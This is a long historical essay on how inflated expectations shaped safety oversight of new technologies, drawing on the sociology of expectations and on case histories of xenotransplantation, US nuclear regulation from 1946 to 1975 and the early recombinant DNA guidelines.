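# How inflated expectations about new technologies shaped their safety oversight, from atomic power to AI

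## How expectations about a technology act on the rules that govern it

Inflated expectations, or hype, are claims about a new technology that run well ahead of the evidence. They have accompanied most major technologies since the Second World War, and they matter to safety because governments often have to decide how to oversee a technology when such claims are at their peak. Sociologists use the word "expectation" more broadly, for any public claim about what a technology will do. Such claims lead people to act now, as when investors buy shares, students choose a field of study, and legislatures vote money or pass laws. Expectations can promise great benefit or warn of great harm, and either kind can be inflated.

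A technology's oversight regime is the set of laws, agencies, committees, reporting duties and budgets through which people monitor its safety and enforce the rules. Since the US Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, governments have built such regimes, or argued about building them, for recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), gene therapy, genetic testing, nanomaterials, fusion and artificial intelligence. Officials in these fields often had to choose before the technology existed in the form that excited or frightened them, when they had only expectations to go on and no record of accidents or benefits. The question is how those expectations affected the rules, and whether they made the rules worse.

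### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the standard account of why new technologies are hard to control. In a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, Collingridge wrote that in a technology's early stages, when society could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Interests contribute to this later difficulty as much as engineering does. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that as a technology spreads, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and groups form with a stake in keeping it. For example, cars are hard to restrict in a city whose suburbs were laid out for them, even when the harm from exhaust fumes is known.

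Collingridge's dilemma is too strong if stated as a law. Governments did remove lead from petrol, though decades late and at some expense, and early regulators are rarely completely ignorant. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and denies that the problem is a true dilemma. Collingridge still thought technology could be controlled, and recommended proceeding in small steps and preferring decisions that people can easily correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reconsider this remedy in light of later work on responsible innovation. The dilemma describes early rule-makers' lack of knowledge, but explains little about what they use in its place.

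### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations studies what people do because someone has made a claim about a technology's future, rather than whether the claim will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a move "from looking into the future to looking at the future". According to *About the network*, the Expectations Network was founded in 2002 and starts from the observation that new fields rely heavily on visionary claims, and that as they mature the early hype often turns out "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Nanotechnology and energy were among its first subjects, in a workshop paper by Borup and Konrad (2004), *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) brought the scattered studies together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. They argue that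 expectations attract money and allies, give people roles, and link laboratories to ministries and stock exchanges.

Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the 2006 synthesis with three others, had worked out the central mechanism in his 1993 doctoral thesis. The mechanism, now known as the promise–requirement cycle, runs roughly as follows. Someone makes a loose promise that a line of research could solve a particular problem. Funders, firms and other researchers take it up, and once enough of them have done so, it becomes part of a common agenda. They then ask what would have to happen for the promise to come true, and the answers become requirements, such as a performance figure to reach, a programme to fund or a milestone to pass by a certain year. Those who made the promise are now expected to deliver results, while those who did not make it find it risky to stand aside, since a rival may get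 there first. In exchange, the researchers gain a protected space, a period in which nobody blames them if the technology does not yet work. When results arrive, people compare them with the milestones and strengthen, qualify or drop the promise, and the next round begins.

In a 1998 article, van Lente and Arie Rip showed this happening to a whole field, membrane technology. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes to desalt water, separate gases and clean the blood of kidney patients, and these had been largely separate pursuits. "Membrane technology" began as a phrase in proposals and policy reports, describing a promising field that did not quite exist. Officials could set up a programme under that name, researchers could describe their work so as to fit the programme, and in time a community of people came to think of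 themselves as membrane technologists. Even a chemist who privately doubted the promise had good reason to apply for the money.

Van Lente's cases concern research agendas and hardly involve safety rules, but the mechanism extends to such rules fairly easily. Once a government has accepted that a technology will bring cures or cheap power, someone is made responsible for removing obstacles to it, and a safety rule that slows it down now has to be defended. An accepted warning can have a similar effect. A committee is assigned to it and needs a budget and a report date, and a legislator who ignores the matter risks blame. Because the theory grew out of the study of promises, whether warnings create duties as readily has to be checked against the historical record.

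Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, adds that the two directions reinforce each other. Telling the public that a technology will remake the living world also implies that a great deal could go wrong, so opponents can use promoters' claims to argue against it. One would then expect calls for strict rules to peak at the same time as calls for generous funding, before there is much evidence for either.

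### How a forecast got into a regulator's decisions

The best worked example in this early literature is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, company staff and regulators in Britain, ran discussion groups with members of the public, and asked them all to recall what they had once expected. In the early 1990s, new methods of putting human genes into pigs seemed to offer a way to prevent hyperacute rejection, the swift immune attack that destroys an organ from another species. A leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A commercial researcher told Brown and Michael that people had thought a pig organ would behave much like a human one once hyperacute rejection was overcome, but there were further immune barriers. Making pig tissue more like human tissue also carried a risk, because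 the closer the resemblance, the more easily a pig's diseases may infect people.

The expectation affected oversight in at least two ways. First, it shaped the committee's membership. A government regulator recalled that the committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons because whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner". But the same committee also had to judge the safety of other uses. Researchers were interested in putting animal cells into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, and the committee lacked the obvious experts on that subject.

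Expectations also affected oversight by changing how regulators weighed harms against benefits. Brown points out that most regulators permit risks today because they expect benefits later. Suppose an official approves an experiment whenever the size of the hoped-for benefit, multiplied by the probability of getting it, exceeds the harm the experiment does. If enthusiasm raises the official's estimate of that probability from 5 to 50 per cent, the same rule permits ten times as much harm. In the mid to late 1990s, British xenotransplantation experiments on primates were among the most severe that the law allowed. A member of the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority told the researchers that people often underplayed the harm to the animals and that the potential benefits were "grossly overestimated". Exaggerating a technology's dangers has the opposite effect, making a rule stricter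 in practice without changing its text.

Expectations then collapsed. Van Lente had noticed that such collapses tend to be sudden, and explained that as doubts accumulate, advocates must promote the technology harder to keep their backers, until the effort becomes too great and support disappears all at once. Brown finds this pattern in the fate of Imutran, the British company at the centre of the field. Its owner, the drug firm Novartis, withdrew the funding almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

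The people who promoted a technology seldom bear the losses from such a collapse. Brown and Michael observe that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price and move on to the next field, while investors, patients and public authorities bear the consequences of the later failure. Governments may also act as promoters. When Iceland licensed its population's genetic data to the company deCODE, the government pressed for citizens to be able to buy the shares on an unregulated market, and by the time Brown wrote, the shares had lost more than 90% of their value. A government that has urged its citizens to invest has a conflict of interest when it regulates the investment.

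The interviews took place after expectations had fallen, and one of the surgeons admitted that people are wise after the event. Brown and Michael call their material a "small fieldwork snapshot" and warn that people tend to revise their memory of old expectations to fit the way things turned out. The testimony about the committee's membership is reliable enough, because others can check the membership list, but the testimony about how naive everybody was is weaker.

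### Who is certain, and who is not

Brown and Michael found that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with knowledge of it. They explained this using the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance. The trough describes how uncertainty varies with people's distance from the production of knowledge. Uncertainty is high among those who do the experiments, because they know how many things had to go right. It is lower among those who use the results without seeing the difficulties behind them. It rises again among people further out, who are committed to a rival technology or oppose this one on moral or political grounds.

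Brown and Michael argue that scientists can doubt their results and still make confident promises in public because the same person fills two roles. Researchers who need investment become users of their own results and speak accordingly, without necessarily feeling any contradiction. Legislators and agency staff mostly use other people's knowledge, which puts them near the bottom of the trough, where uncertainty seems lowest. The specialists they call in to correct this may arrive in their promotional role. An expert could therefore be sincere both at a hearing and in the lab, yet say things that point to different rules.

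The trough narrows over time, since users learn of the difficulties too. By the early 2000s nearly everyone in the study described xenotransplantation as a story of early promise followed by obstruction, but they disagreed about whether it held a lesson for newer technologies. A biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells, the new enthusiasm, would run into the "same brick walls", and blamed the pressure to raise money. A renal surgeon who had lived through the xenotransplantation episode saw no reason to expect obstacles on the same scale, because putting a pig's kidney into a human being was "an unnatural thing to do" and growing human cells was not. Brown, quoting the same surgeon's recollections, identifies the speaker as a member of the regulatory authority. The surgeon had therefore seen the hype and regulated under it, yet did not apply the lesson to stem cells. This is one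 interview, and the surgeon may have been right about the biology, but it counts against the idea that going through one disappointment prepares a regulator for the next.

### The hype cycle and its critics

The most familiar picture of how expectations change over time is a curve drawn in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner. It plots expectations against time. After a "technology trigger", expectations climb steeply to the "peak of inflated expectations", fall into the "trough of disillusionment", then rise more gently along the "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Fenn meant the curve as a warning to corporate buyers, an "adopter beware type of message", according to an interview in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of the book *After Hype*. Gartner later came to advise clients on how to profit from the curve, for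 instance by adopting a technology while others were disillusioned with it, and it now offers its charts as a way to know what to invest in, and when.

The curve does badly as a general law of technology. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not match the firm's reports. They suggested that scholars build the idea of peaks and disappointments into existing models of the technology life cycle, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. Brown and Michael had already pointed out that any scheme of this type is circular if it takes high expectations as the sign that a technology is young and then explains those expectations by its youth. The curve lacks the independent measure of a technology's progress needed to avoid this problem.

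The line in the drawing always climbs out of the trough, and Gartner allows for failure only with a label, "obsolete before plateau", that it attaches to some of the technologies on its charts. But the researcher who foresaw brick walls for stem cells thought xenotransplantation was in a long decline and could not say whether it would ever have a second phase. Many other technologies never have a peak. In the 1980s, industrial robots fascinated politicians and journalists, while the programmable logic controller, a plain box that runs factory machinery, went almost unnoticed, though it arguably changed industry more.

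Some technologies go through a cycle of hype and disappointment, in which expectations rise and then fall when results come late or are smaller than promised. Van Lente's account gives a reason why the fall may be abrupt. It is therefore useful to know when in the cycle a safety rule was made. Legislators who act near a peak may pass a law that outlasts the excitement. An agency whose budget depends on the same excitement may lose its inspectors when the money goes, even though the hazard remains. But nobody can tell from the hype curve where a technology stands today, let alone whether it will recover. The curve is a sales aid, so an expected trough is not a good reason for a regulator to relax oversight.

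*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* is part of an effort to study hype more rigorously. *After Hype* ends by calling for an interdisciplinary field of "hype studies", which would follow hype from its creation through its evaluation to its effects, without assuming at the outset that it is either fraud or foresight. The book distinguishes "wild" hype, the unchecked claims of visionary entrepreneurs, from "tamed" hype, which professional analysts question, rank and categorise. Companies learn what the analysts look for and shape their promises to suit. The evidence comes from the market for digital products, where a bad judgement costs a buyer money, and it would be rash to assume that claims about safety are tamed in a similar way. Some claims also go untamed, such as what some writers on AI call "deep hype", promises set so far in the future that no one can check them now.

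### What makes an expectation inflated

Any history of this kind depends on whether hype can be separated from substance before the results are in. A common scholarly view holds that it cannot. The same chapter, *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, argues instead that although analysts cannot verify a promise in advance, they can judge which promises are more plausible early enough to guide a decision. It concedes that the extent of this change still needs empirical proof.

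For judging safety rules, an expectation should count as inflated if it was much stronger than the evidence available at the time supported. This is fairer than using hindsight, which would condemn officials for failing to know what nobody knew. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain has not exaggerated just because the day stays dry, but one who guarantees rain on the strength of a single cloud has exaggerated even if it pours. In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland put a gene-edited pig's heart into a living patient, who survived for about two months. Xenotransplantation was therefore far from an absurd idea, but the forecast of trials in 1996 was still inflated, because it rested on the solution of one problem, as if no others remained.

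Applying the test requires a dated claim and a record of what people knew at that date. The record includes experiments, accident reports and the stated doubts of those close to the work, which the certainty trough gives us special reason to look for. Suspicious signs include a firm date given without a reason, an untested extrapolation from animals or models to the world at large, and a number repeated without its assumptions, like the trillion-dollar market that promoters of nanotechnology liked to cite. Some cases will be borderline, since "much stronger" is a matter of judgement and experts at the time may have disagreed about the evidence itself. The test can also show that an expectation was much weaker than the evidence supported, which would leave officials who acted on it unprepared for something they could have foreseen.

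Warnings need the same scrutiny as promises, but they are harder to check afterwards. People notice when a promised cure fails to appear, but when a predicted disaster fails to appear, either the danger was never real or the precautions worked. The absence of accidents therefore proves neither that the warnings were hysterical nor that the agency did its job well. Oversight can go wrong by acting on a danger that is not real (a false alarm) or by failing to act on one that is (a missed alarm). Exaggerating a technology's dangers makes false alarms more likely, while exaggerating its benefits makes missed alarms more likely, as with the primate experiments, where the hoped-for organs were given so much weight. But a false alarm can also come from a sober reading of misleading evidence, in which case hype is not to blame.

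### Questions for each case

For any one technology, a few questions can help test whether expectations shaped its oversight. What did people expect, who said so, and when? What evidence was there at the time for the promised benefits and for the dangers? What then changed in the oversight regime? A new duty, a lost power, a different committee or a smaller budget counts as a change, but a speech or a report alone does not. Did the change follow the evidence, the expectations or something else, such as an accident, a lawsuit, an election or an industry's wish to avoid a cost?

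That last question is the hardest, and the order of events only partly answers it. Relaxing a rule after years of reassuring experiments looks like a response to evidence, while relaxing it after a change of government, with no new data, does not. The reasons officials gave at the time and the options they rejected also help. Sometimes we cannot separate the causes. When Novartis abandoned Imutran, bad results and falling confidence arrived together, so the timing alone cannot show which led the company to withdraw its money.

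## Atomic power, 1946–1975: one agency to promote and to regulate

Both the promises and the fears about atomic energy began with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Americans then watched newsreels of further bomb tests while politicians, scientists and journalists described possible peacetime uses of the atom. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) cites a Newsweek list of ideas that included large power stations, atomic cars and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer cool in summer and warm in winter.

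Fear influenced the first law more than high expectations did. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government kept a monopoly on nuclear materials, restricted technical information and put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, find that officials feared Britain or the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". As hydrogen bombs grew more terrible, officials also wanted to show that the atom could do good. A shortage of electricity had little to do with the change, according to Walker and Wellock.

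The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to encourage wide use of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from its hazards. The commission already made nuclear weapons, so safety was the newest of its three jobs. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby expressed the prevailing worry that a great benefit to mankind might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". But AEC officials knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry, so even enthusiasts had a reason to care about safety.

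Much of this history comes from J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, who both worked as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator. Walker writes that the NRC gave him full access to documents and did not interfere with his conclusions. Both men criticise the AEC sharply, but the NRC has some reason to favour a history that attributes the worst faults to its predecessor.

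### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted that great famines would end and people would live much longer. Critics have quoted the remark about electricity ever since as the nuclear industry's broken promise. Defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor.

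Strauss was much more likely to have meant fission than fusion. The case for fusion rests mainly on a 1980 article by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, which argued that Strauss championed a fusion programme but could not name it because it was still secret. Wellock examined this argument for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no support for it in Strauss's papers. The notes AEC staff prepared for the speech dealt with reactors. A few days later, when radio journalists asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

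Even by the standards of 1954, people in the business considered the forecast inflated. The journal *Electrical World* called it a "delusion". The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, so even free fuel would not make electricity free. Strauss had told the audience that the prediction was personal and that a serious government body should not make any. The forecast therefore explains little about why the AEC regulated as it did. The more modest expectation that the United States must have working civilian reactors soon, and that private firms would build them, had far more effect.

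### Permits before proof

This expectation turned into a requirement much as van Lente's theory predicts. In January 1955 the AEC offered utilities free research in its laboratories and free use of nuclear fuel for seven years if they would pay to build demonstration plants. Democrats on the Joint Committee thought the response too slow, and in 1956 they proposed a bill to have the government build six reactors itself, which failed narrowly. The AEC had based its policy on private enterprise and now badly needed private reactors to show that the policy was working.

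The commission was already reviewing an application from the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison. The company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type meant to produce more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June 1956, with the application still under review, Strauss told a congressional hearing that he intended to be at the ground-breaking on 8 August. The commissioners granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance, who explained that waiting for proper assurance might delay a very important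 programme.

The historical record seldom contains such direct evidence that a hoped-for benefit changed a safety decision. In the AEC's defence, it licensed reactors in two steps, and the company would have to settle the open questions before it could load fuel. Nobody could have written complete standards for designs that did not yet exist, and the commissioners thought the chances of resolving the doubts were very good. But the second step came after the utilities had spent their money, so the AEC had postponed the hard judgement to the stage when, as Collingridge warned, control becomes costly.

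### The accident study and the insurance law

Liability was a more immediate worry for the utilities than the licence. If a reactor contaminated a city, the claims could ruin its owner, and no insurer had ever covered such a risk. According to Mazuzan and Walker, insurance companies formed pools that could together offer about $60 million per reactor, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. This was still not enough, and a General Electric manager told the Joint Committee that the company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress provided further cover.

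To find out how large the claims might be, Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, asked the AEC in July 1956 for a study of reactor accidents. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did much of the work, and the AEC published the results in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. The report considered a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, and placed it about 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007). In the worst case, the reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building, meant to keep radioactivity in, failed. The report estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

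The study judged an accident causing $7 billion in damage extremely unlikely, but there was little basis for a figure. AEC officials had warned at the outset that on many points the study could offer only "intelligent guesses". *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the AEC polled experts and arrived at a chance of around one in a million per reactor per year, while conceding that nobody would ever know the exact number. At that chance, the expected damage from such an accident was $7,000 a year for each reactor, a trivial insurance premium for a power station. At one in 500, it would have been $14 million a year, which would have made nuclear power very hard to sell.

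In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would pay up to $500 million on top of the $60 million available from private insurance. The Act limited the industry's liability to the total of $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the damage in the worst case. The AEC had at first opposed any ceiling, because nobody could estimate the damage reliably. Anderson picked the figure rather arbitrarily to avoid giving industry a "blank check". If the damage exceeded the limit, victims would have to ask Congress for more.

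Anderson, who was angry about the Lake Erie permit, attached three safety reforms to the insurance bill. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards became a statutory body, its reports on licence applications became public, and every reactor application required a public hearing. The AEC disliked all three reforms but accepted them to get the insurance. Fear of a catastrophe justified the subsidy, and the industry's need for it gave Congress the leverage to make licensing more public. WASH-740's figures made the case for federal cover hard to dismiss, but the report did not cause the law, since negotiations over insurance had begun two years earlier.

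WASH-740's estimates continued to influence opinion after the debate. Time magazine later judged that the report had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any argument by a nuclear critic. When the Joint Committee asked for an update in 1964, in preparation for renewing Price-Anderson, the AEC hoped for lower estimates, but the new ones were higher because reactors had grown. According to Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, one early estimate was as high as 45,000 deaths, and Brookhaven's scientists decided to leave casualties out. They estimated the damage at $17 billion.

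The AEC then hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of such an accident. Drawing on 1,500 reactor-years of operation, the firm was 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. This limit is high mostly because the record was short. If a reactor has a chance *p* of catastrophe each year, the chance of 1,500 years without one is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.002, or one in 500. By the same arithmetic, supporting the earlier figure of one in a million would take about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, so operating experience could neither confirm nor refute the AEC's confidence.

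Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC, saw that the damage would look too small to justify Price-Anderson if the study assumed that the safety systems worked, but that opponents of nuclear power would quote the results if it assumed that they failed. Beck showed the drafts to the industry's own safety committee, whose chairman proposed sending Congress a brief statement instead. In June 1965 the AEC reported in a two-page letter that a major accident was now less likely but could do more harm, and Congress renewed the law for ten years. Commissioner John Palfrey had warned colleagues that they were treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" though too large for manufacturers to bear. Palfrey nevertheless went along, and told a campaigner who asked for the study that no new report existed. In Walker's view, the AEC withheld nothing that engineers needed, but its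 commitment to developing nuclear power compromised the integrity of its regulation.

### Bigger reactors, little experience

While the AEC was debating what to publish, the market it had been trying to create for ten years suddenly appeared. In 1963 General Electric had offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to start a rush of orders. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts. But utilities took the prices as a sign that nuclear power had become competitive, and they also wanted to avoid the cost of cleaning up coal smoke. They ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, by which time nuclear plants made up nearly half of the generating capacity they bought.

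The new reactors were also much larger. Within a few years, manufacturers went from designs of 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although nobody had run a reactor much above 200. This approach, which they called "design by extrapolation", had worked for coal-fired stations until those also began to disappoint.

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent but its regulatory staff by only about 50 per cent, leaving each employee with four to five times as much work. The heavier workload strained oversight but did not simply loosen it. The average time to review a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and a utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

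### Would the cooling water reach the core?

A reactor keeps producing heat after it has shut down, because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel unless the emergency core cooling system quickly supplies fresh water. In small reactors, experts had trusted the containment building to hold even if the fuel melted. In 1966, while reviewing large reactors planned for Dresden and for Indian Point near New York, they realised that a bigger molten core might break through the building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency water reaching the fuel, and engineers had hardly tested whether it would.

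Some members of the safeguards committee wanted stronger containment. General Electric preferred to make the cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not happen, and an AEC task force largely agreed. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design criteria required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin", although it also added many requirements for backup equipment. The AEC eased the containment requirement at the height of the ordering boom, just after learning that the danger was greater than it had thought.

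The AEC relied heavily on emergency cooling but was slow to test it. It planned an experimental reactor in Idaho for the tests, but weak management, a design change and reduced funding delayed the project. The AEC also moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, despite objections from its own regulatory staff and the safeguards committee. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman through the 1960s, called the breeder "a priority national goal".

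Researchers finally ran preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971. They heated a model core nine inches long (a real one measures 144), let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant's path, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break without touching the core. The tests showed that the AEC's methods for predicting such accidents were unreliable, but not that real emergency cooling systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in many ways besides its size.

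The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that limited the heat a reactor could generate and would force some plants to run at lower power. Critics called the rules vague, and scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared some of their doubts. The AEC therefore held public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for all plants at once instead of fighting over it in every licence case. The hearings took up 135 days in 1972 and 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. The testimony revealed that the agency's experts disagreed about the rules, and opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who dissented. The final rules differed from the interim ones in small but important ways.

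Manufacturers were sometimes far more certain of reactor safety than the AEC's specialists. In a related dispute, General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut itself down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the estimate "nonsense", and experts in three countries put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. General Electric's estimate is a clear case of an inflated expectation about safety rather than cheap power.

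### Other explanations

Military secrecy, as well as hype, may have contributed to these failings, since the AEC had grown out of the wartime bomb project and weapons took up much of its attention. Habits of secrecy probably made it easier to refuse the governor of Michigan a copy of the safeguards committee's report on the Lake Erie reactor. But secrecy cannot explain why the AEC showed the 1965 drafts of its accident study to industry and hid them from the public. When its officials discussed their reasons with one another, they cited public acceptance and the growth of nuclear power.

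Pressure from industry explains more. Manufacturers demanded insurance, asked the AEC to withhold the accident study and complained constantly about delay. But in the 1950s utilities were warier of nuclear power than the government was, and the AEC had to coax them into it. Companies' threats to withdraw mattered largely because Congress and the AEC had promised a private nuclear industry. To that extent, the promise affected oversight through industry pressure, and the two explanations overlap.

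The AEC's best defence is that nobody in 1956 or 1967 could have known how a large reactor would behave in a severe accident. Walker and Wellock credit it with drafting its early regulations carefully from the best science available, and with never claiming that accidents were impossible. It assumed bad conditions when it reviewed designs, and it imposed requirements that the industry fought. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that the rules allowed in liquid waste, and in 1971 the AEC proposed to cut the permitted levels roughly a hundredfold. But uncertainty about accidents does not explain why the AEC took money from the tests that would have reduced it, or why it kept the results from its own overseers. The commitment to rapid development also influenced those decisions and the Lake Erie permit.

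### The split of 1974

Anderson had suggested a separate regulator as early as 1956. The AEC's staff replied that good engineers would not join a purely regulatory body and that inspectors needed daily contact with the people who designed reactors. A study for the Joint Committee found these arguments persuasive while the industry was young. The AEC instead put its regulatory staff under a director who, from 1961, reported directly to the commissioners.

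By the early 1970s the industry had more than 100 reactors on order or running, and critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told industry leaders not to expect the agency to fight their political battles. The final push came from the Arab oil embargo of 1973, after which President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, license them faster. Safety regulation was therefore separated from promotion partly because of a wish for more reactors. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the AEC's two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over development, and the NRC took over regulation.

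NRC officials now made the final decisions on safety, and nobody in their own agency could overrule them for the sake of the breeder programme. But they did the same licensing work under the 1954 Act, and they inherited the AEC's unresolved technical questions and its assumption that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with the break of a large pipe.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. The accident suggests that the AEC had missed some dangers because of the state of the engineering rather than its double mandate, since they were still being missed after four years under a separate regulator. The NRC later recognised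 that similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

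## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1982: strict rules relaxed as evidence came in

Scientists who join DNA from different organisms usually insert the resulting recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most American research on the technique and also wrote its safety rules, so like the AEC it both promoted and regulated the technology. But the AEC had begun with high expectations and learned about the dangers late, whereas the NIH was warned of possible dangers at the start. It imposed strict rules before anyone had been harmed, then relaxed them over the next six years.

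Alarm about recombinant DNA began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and later described the state of such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who directed the NIH when it issued its rules, reports that Berg consulted other scientists and put off inserting the hybrid into the bacterium.

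By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to splice DNA. They used an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Biologists now worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up antibiotic resistance, a toxin gene or tumour virus DNA, and then spread outside the laboratory.

### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. The eleven signatories conceded that they had little data for judging the potential risks. Researchers kept to the pause, and on 7 October the government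 set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to advise the NIH on guidelines.

About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the paused research. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to proceed with safeguards. Four or five opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) proposed that precautions "should be greater at the beginning" and change as knowledge improved. It also acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than the participants then suspected.

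Fear of outside control helped produce this agreement. The evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers described what could happen to a laboratory in court, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. The day after the vote, the RAC met for the first time and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

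### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how the guidelines sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each type to two sorts of barrier. One of these, physical containment, had four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing inward through the whole room. P4 required scientists to work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

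Biological containment, an idea that took hold at Asilomar, meant using organisms unlikely to survive if they escaped. Its lowest level, EK1, allowed K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel. For EK2, scientists had to disable the strain further, for instance by making it need nutrients scarce in nature, so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm that survival rate, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

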